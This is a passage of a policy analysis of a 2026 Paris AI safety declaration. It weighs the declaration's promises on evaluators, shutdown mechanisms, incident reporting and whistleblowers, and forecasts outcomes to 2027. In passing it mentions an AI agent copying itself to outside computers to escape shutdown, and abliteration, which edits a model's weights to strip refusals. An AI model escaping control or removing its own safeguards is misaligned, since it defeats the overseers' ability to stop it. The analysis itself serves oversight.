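| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Deliverable | Each government | Covers concerns about "systemic risks" raised "on reasonable grounds" |

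None of these promises has a deadline, and the declaration sets no shared limit on risk. It doesn't schedule another meeting, though even the Bletchley Declaration did. It also doesn't define "frontier model", so it is unclear whether the developers' promises apply to Synthesia, which makes AI video, or Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models.

The word "appropriate" appears only twice in the declaration, both times in the clause on independent evaluators. That clause also requires any support for evaluators to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company whose existing arrangement lets it redact most of an evaluator's report could keep that arrangement. The company could probably also cite the clause if the White House again asked it to withhold a new model from British testers until American testers had finished.

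The promise of "strict compliance" adds little for now, despite its much firmer wording. Companies in the EU already have to comply with the AI Act, and in Britain there is little for them to comply with. Governments could make the promise more demanding, because it covers standards that authorities have "established or recognized". If Britain formally recognised a voluntary testing standard, the companies would have promised to follow it strictly.

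The shutdown promise is not qualified by "as appropriate", and it covers models that a company is still training or using only internally. The Bletchley talks on testing were mostly about models intended for public release. But any developer can presumably stop its own training run already by cutting off the computing power. An agent that has copied itself to someone else's computers would be harder to stop, and a company could argue that such an agent is no longer "within their control". The same goes for open-weight models that people have downloaded. The companies also promised only to have the mechanisms and did not say when they would use them, so the promise is a weak constraint.

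On incidents, the signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are much weaker. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information. A government could meet that wording without doing anything new.

The whistleblower promise is more concrete, since anyone can check whether a government has opened a reporting channel. Opening the channel is a deliverable, but protecting people who use it from retaliation may require new law. Most OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft employees who work on frontier models are in the United States, which did not sign. France could take a report from an engineer in San Francisco but could do little if her employer fired her for it. California's SB 53 would protect some of these employees.

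Several other passages are not promises. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers "acknowledge the risk" of abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

### The case for it and against it

The French think tank CeSIA, which works on preventing major AI risks, thinks the declaration is too weak, according to Stanciuc. It had made a similar complaint about the New Delhi summit, whose declaration grouped its aims under seven "chakras". CeSIA titled that critique *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

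The Paris declaration imposes some constraint, because a developer with no way to stop its own model would be breaking a promise. But the declaration sets no penalty for breaking that promise. CeSIA is right to worry about this, because signatories seem to have faced few consequences for earlier failures.

Macron argued that AI is advancing quickly and already poses "real risks to our collective security", and that the people who build it and those who govern it must act together to make it safe. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists the priorities he announced: independent public assessments of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The declaration brings the two groups together in one text, whereas ministers and companies signed separate ones at Seoul. A framework that evaluators and developers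 write together might also be easier to use than one that governments write alone.

The civil society signatories are some evidence that the declaration has value. SaferAI had published the most detailed critique of companies' safety frameworks, and LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI. Neither accepts companies' assurances easily. They could still have signed a weak text to keep their influence over what comes next.

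Macron also overstated the outcome, as British ministers had done after Bletchley and Seoul. He wrote that everyone had made commitments on the three priorities, but the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part. He called the evaluations independent and public, but the text lets developers decide when outside evaluation is appropriate and lets signatories withhold sensitive findings.

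Downs found that a small environmental agreement can achieve more than a large one if its members accept stricter terms. The Paris Declaration has few members but no enforcement, so his finding gives little reason for optimism about it.

### What to expect by the end of 2027

Signatories fully kept six of the ten earlier deliverable promises, and a single government or organisation could mostly carry out each of those six alone. No promise in the Paris Declaration can be carried out that way, so signatories will probably fully keep a smaller share of even its deliverable promises.

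| Promise | Expected by the end of 2027 | What would count against this |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Kept, but as guidance that nobody has to follow | No framework appears, or its terms lead a company to hold back a model |
| Findings and repository | Partly kept: testing tools and selected results | Every developer that signed publishes comparable results, including unflattering ones |
| Compliance with standards | Partly kept: mostly where the EU already requires it | A signatory outside the EU sets or recognises a new standard, and companies follow it |
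| Disclosure of capabilities and risks | Partly kept: much from OpenAI and Anthropic, less from others | Mistral publishes the safety framework it promised at Seoul, and the smaller developers report in similar detail |
| Independent evaluators | Partly kept: real access at a few companies, on their terms | Every developer gives access before each major release, or an evaluator's objection delays one |
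| Shutdown mechanisms | Ungraded: companies say that they have them | An outside evaluator tests the mechanisms and publishes the result, or an incident shows that one failed |
| Incident reporting | Partly kept: reports where the law requires them, and some voluntary ones | Signatories agree on one classification, and companies in several countries use it |
| Whistleblower channels | Partly kept: some governments open or already have one | All nine governments offer a channel with legal protection, or none does anything new |

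The expectation about the common framework is the least certain, at perhaps 60%. The network of safety institutes is the obvious author, and the declaration recognises that it "can play" a role. The network took about 20 months from its first meeting to finish its first guidance document, so it could not easily write a new framework by the end of 2027. But the signatories promised to build on existing frameworks, and they could adopt much of that guidance. The framework may still not appear, because the declaration assigns the drafting to nobody, as happened with the Seoul thresholds. The United States could also slow the work, because it belongs to the network but did not sign the declaration.

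The repository will probably take longer. Its closest precedent is the reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, which opened 16 months after the code. At the same pace, the repository would open in March 2028, and the Hiroshima scheme had the advantage of the OECD as host. A website with benchmarks and testing protocols could appear sooner, but results would be comparable only if evaluators adopted the same format.

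Support for independent evaluators is the easiest expectation to be confident about, because some of it already exists. METR had finished its work inside Anthropic before the meeting. OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors a week after the meeting, but it had already pledged access in September, so the Paris Declaration deserves little credit for them. New access at Microsoft, Mistral or Cohere would be better evidence that the declaration changed something, provided that no law required it.

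The three EU countries that signed may argue that a suitable channel for whistleblowers already exists, because the EU's AI Office has taken anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act since November 2025. That would satisfy part of the promise without any new action. If Britain, Canada or Japan opened a channel for frontier AI and protected the people who used it, governments would be adopting a form of verification they have mostly neglected.

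If developers open themselves to evaluators and prove that their shutdown mechanisms work, while governments fail to produce a framework or repository, the pattern since 2023 will have reversed. One accord would not outweigh the earlier record, but its outcome would be hard to explain by how easy reports and institutions are to produce.

Competition could weaken the constraints before then. On 3 December, less than a month after the declaration, Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that the groups' aim was to "win the AI race". A company trying to win can still admit evaluators, but it has less reason to accept a delay if they find a problem.

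Governments will have at least two chances in 2027 to set deadlines for the promises and assign the work: the AI summit in Geneva and the G20. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to promote international AI standards at the G20. Because the United States and China are members, Britain would have to persuade the two governments whose absence from Paris matters most.
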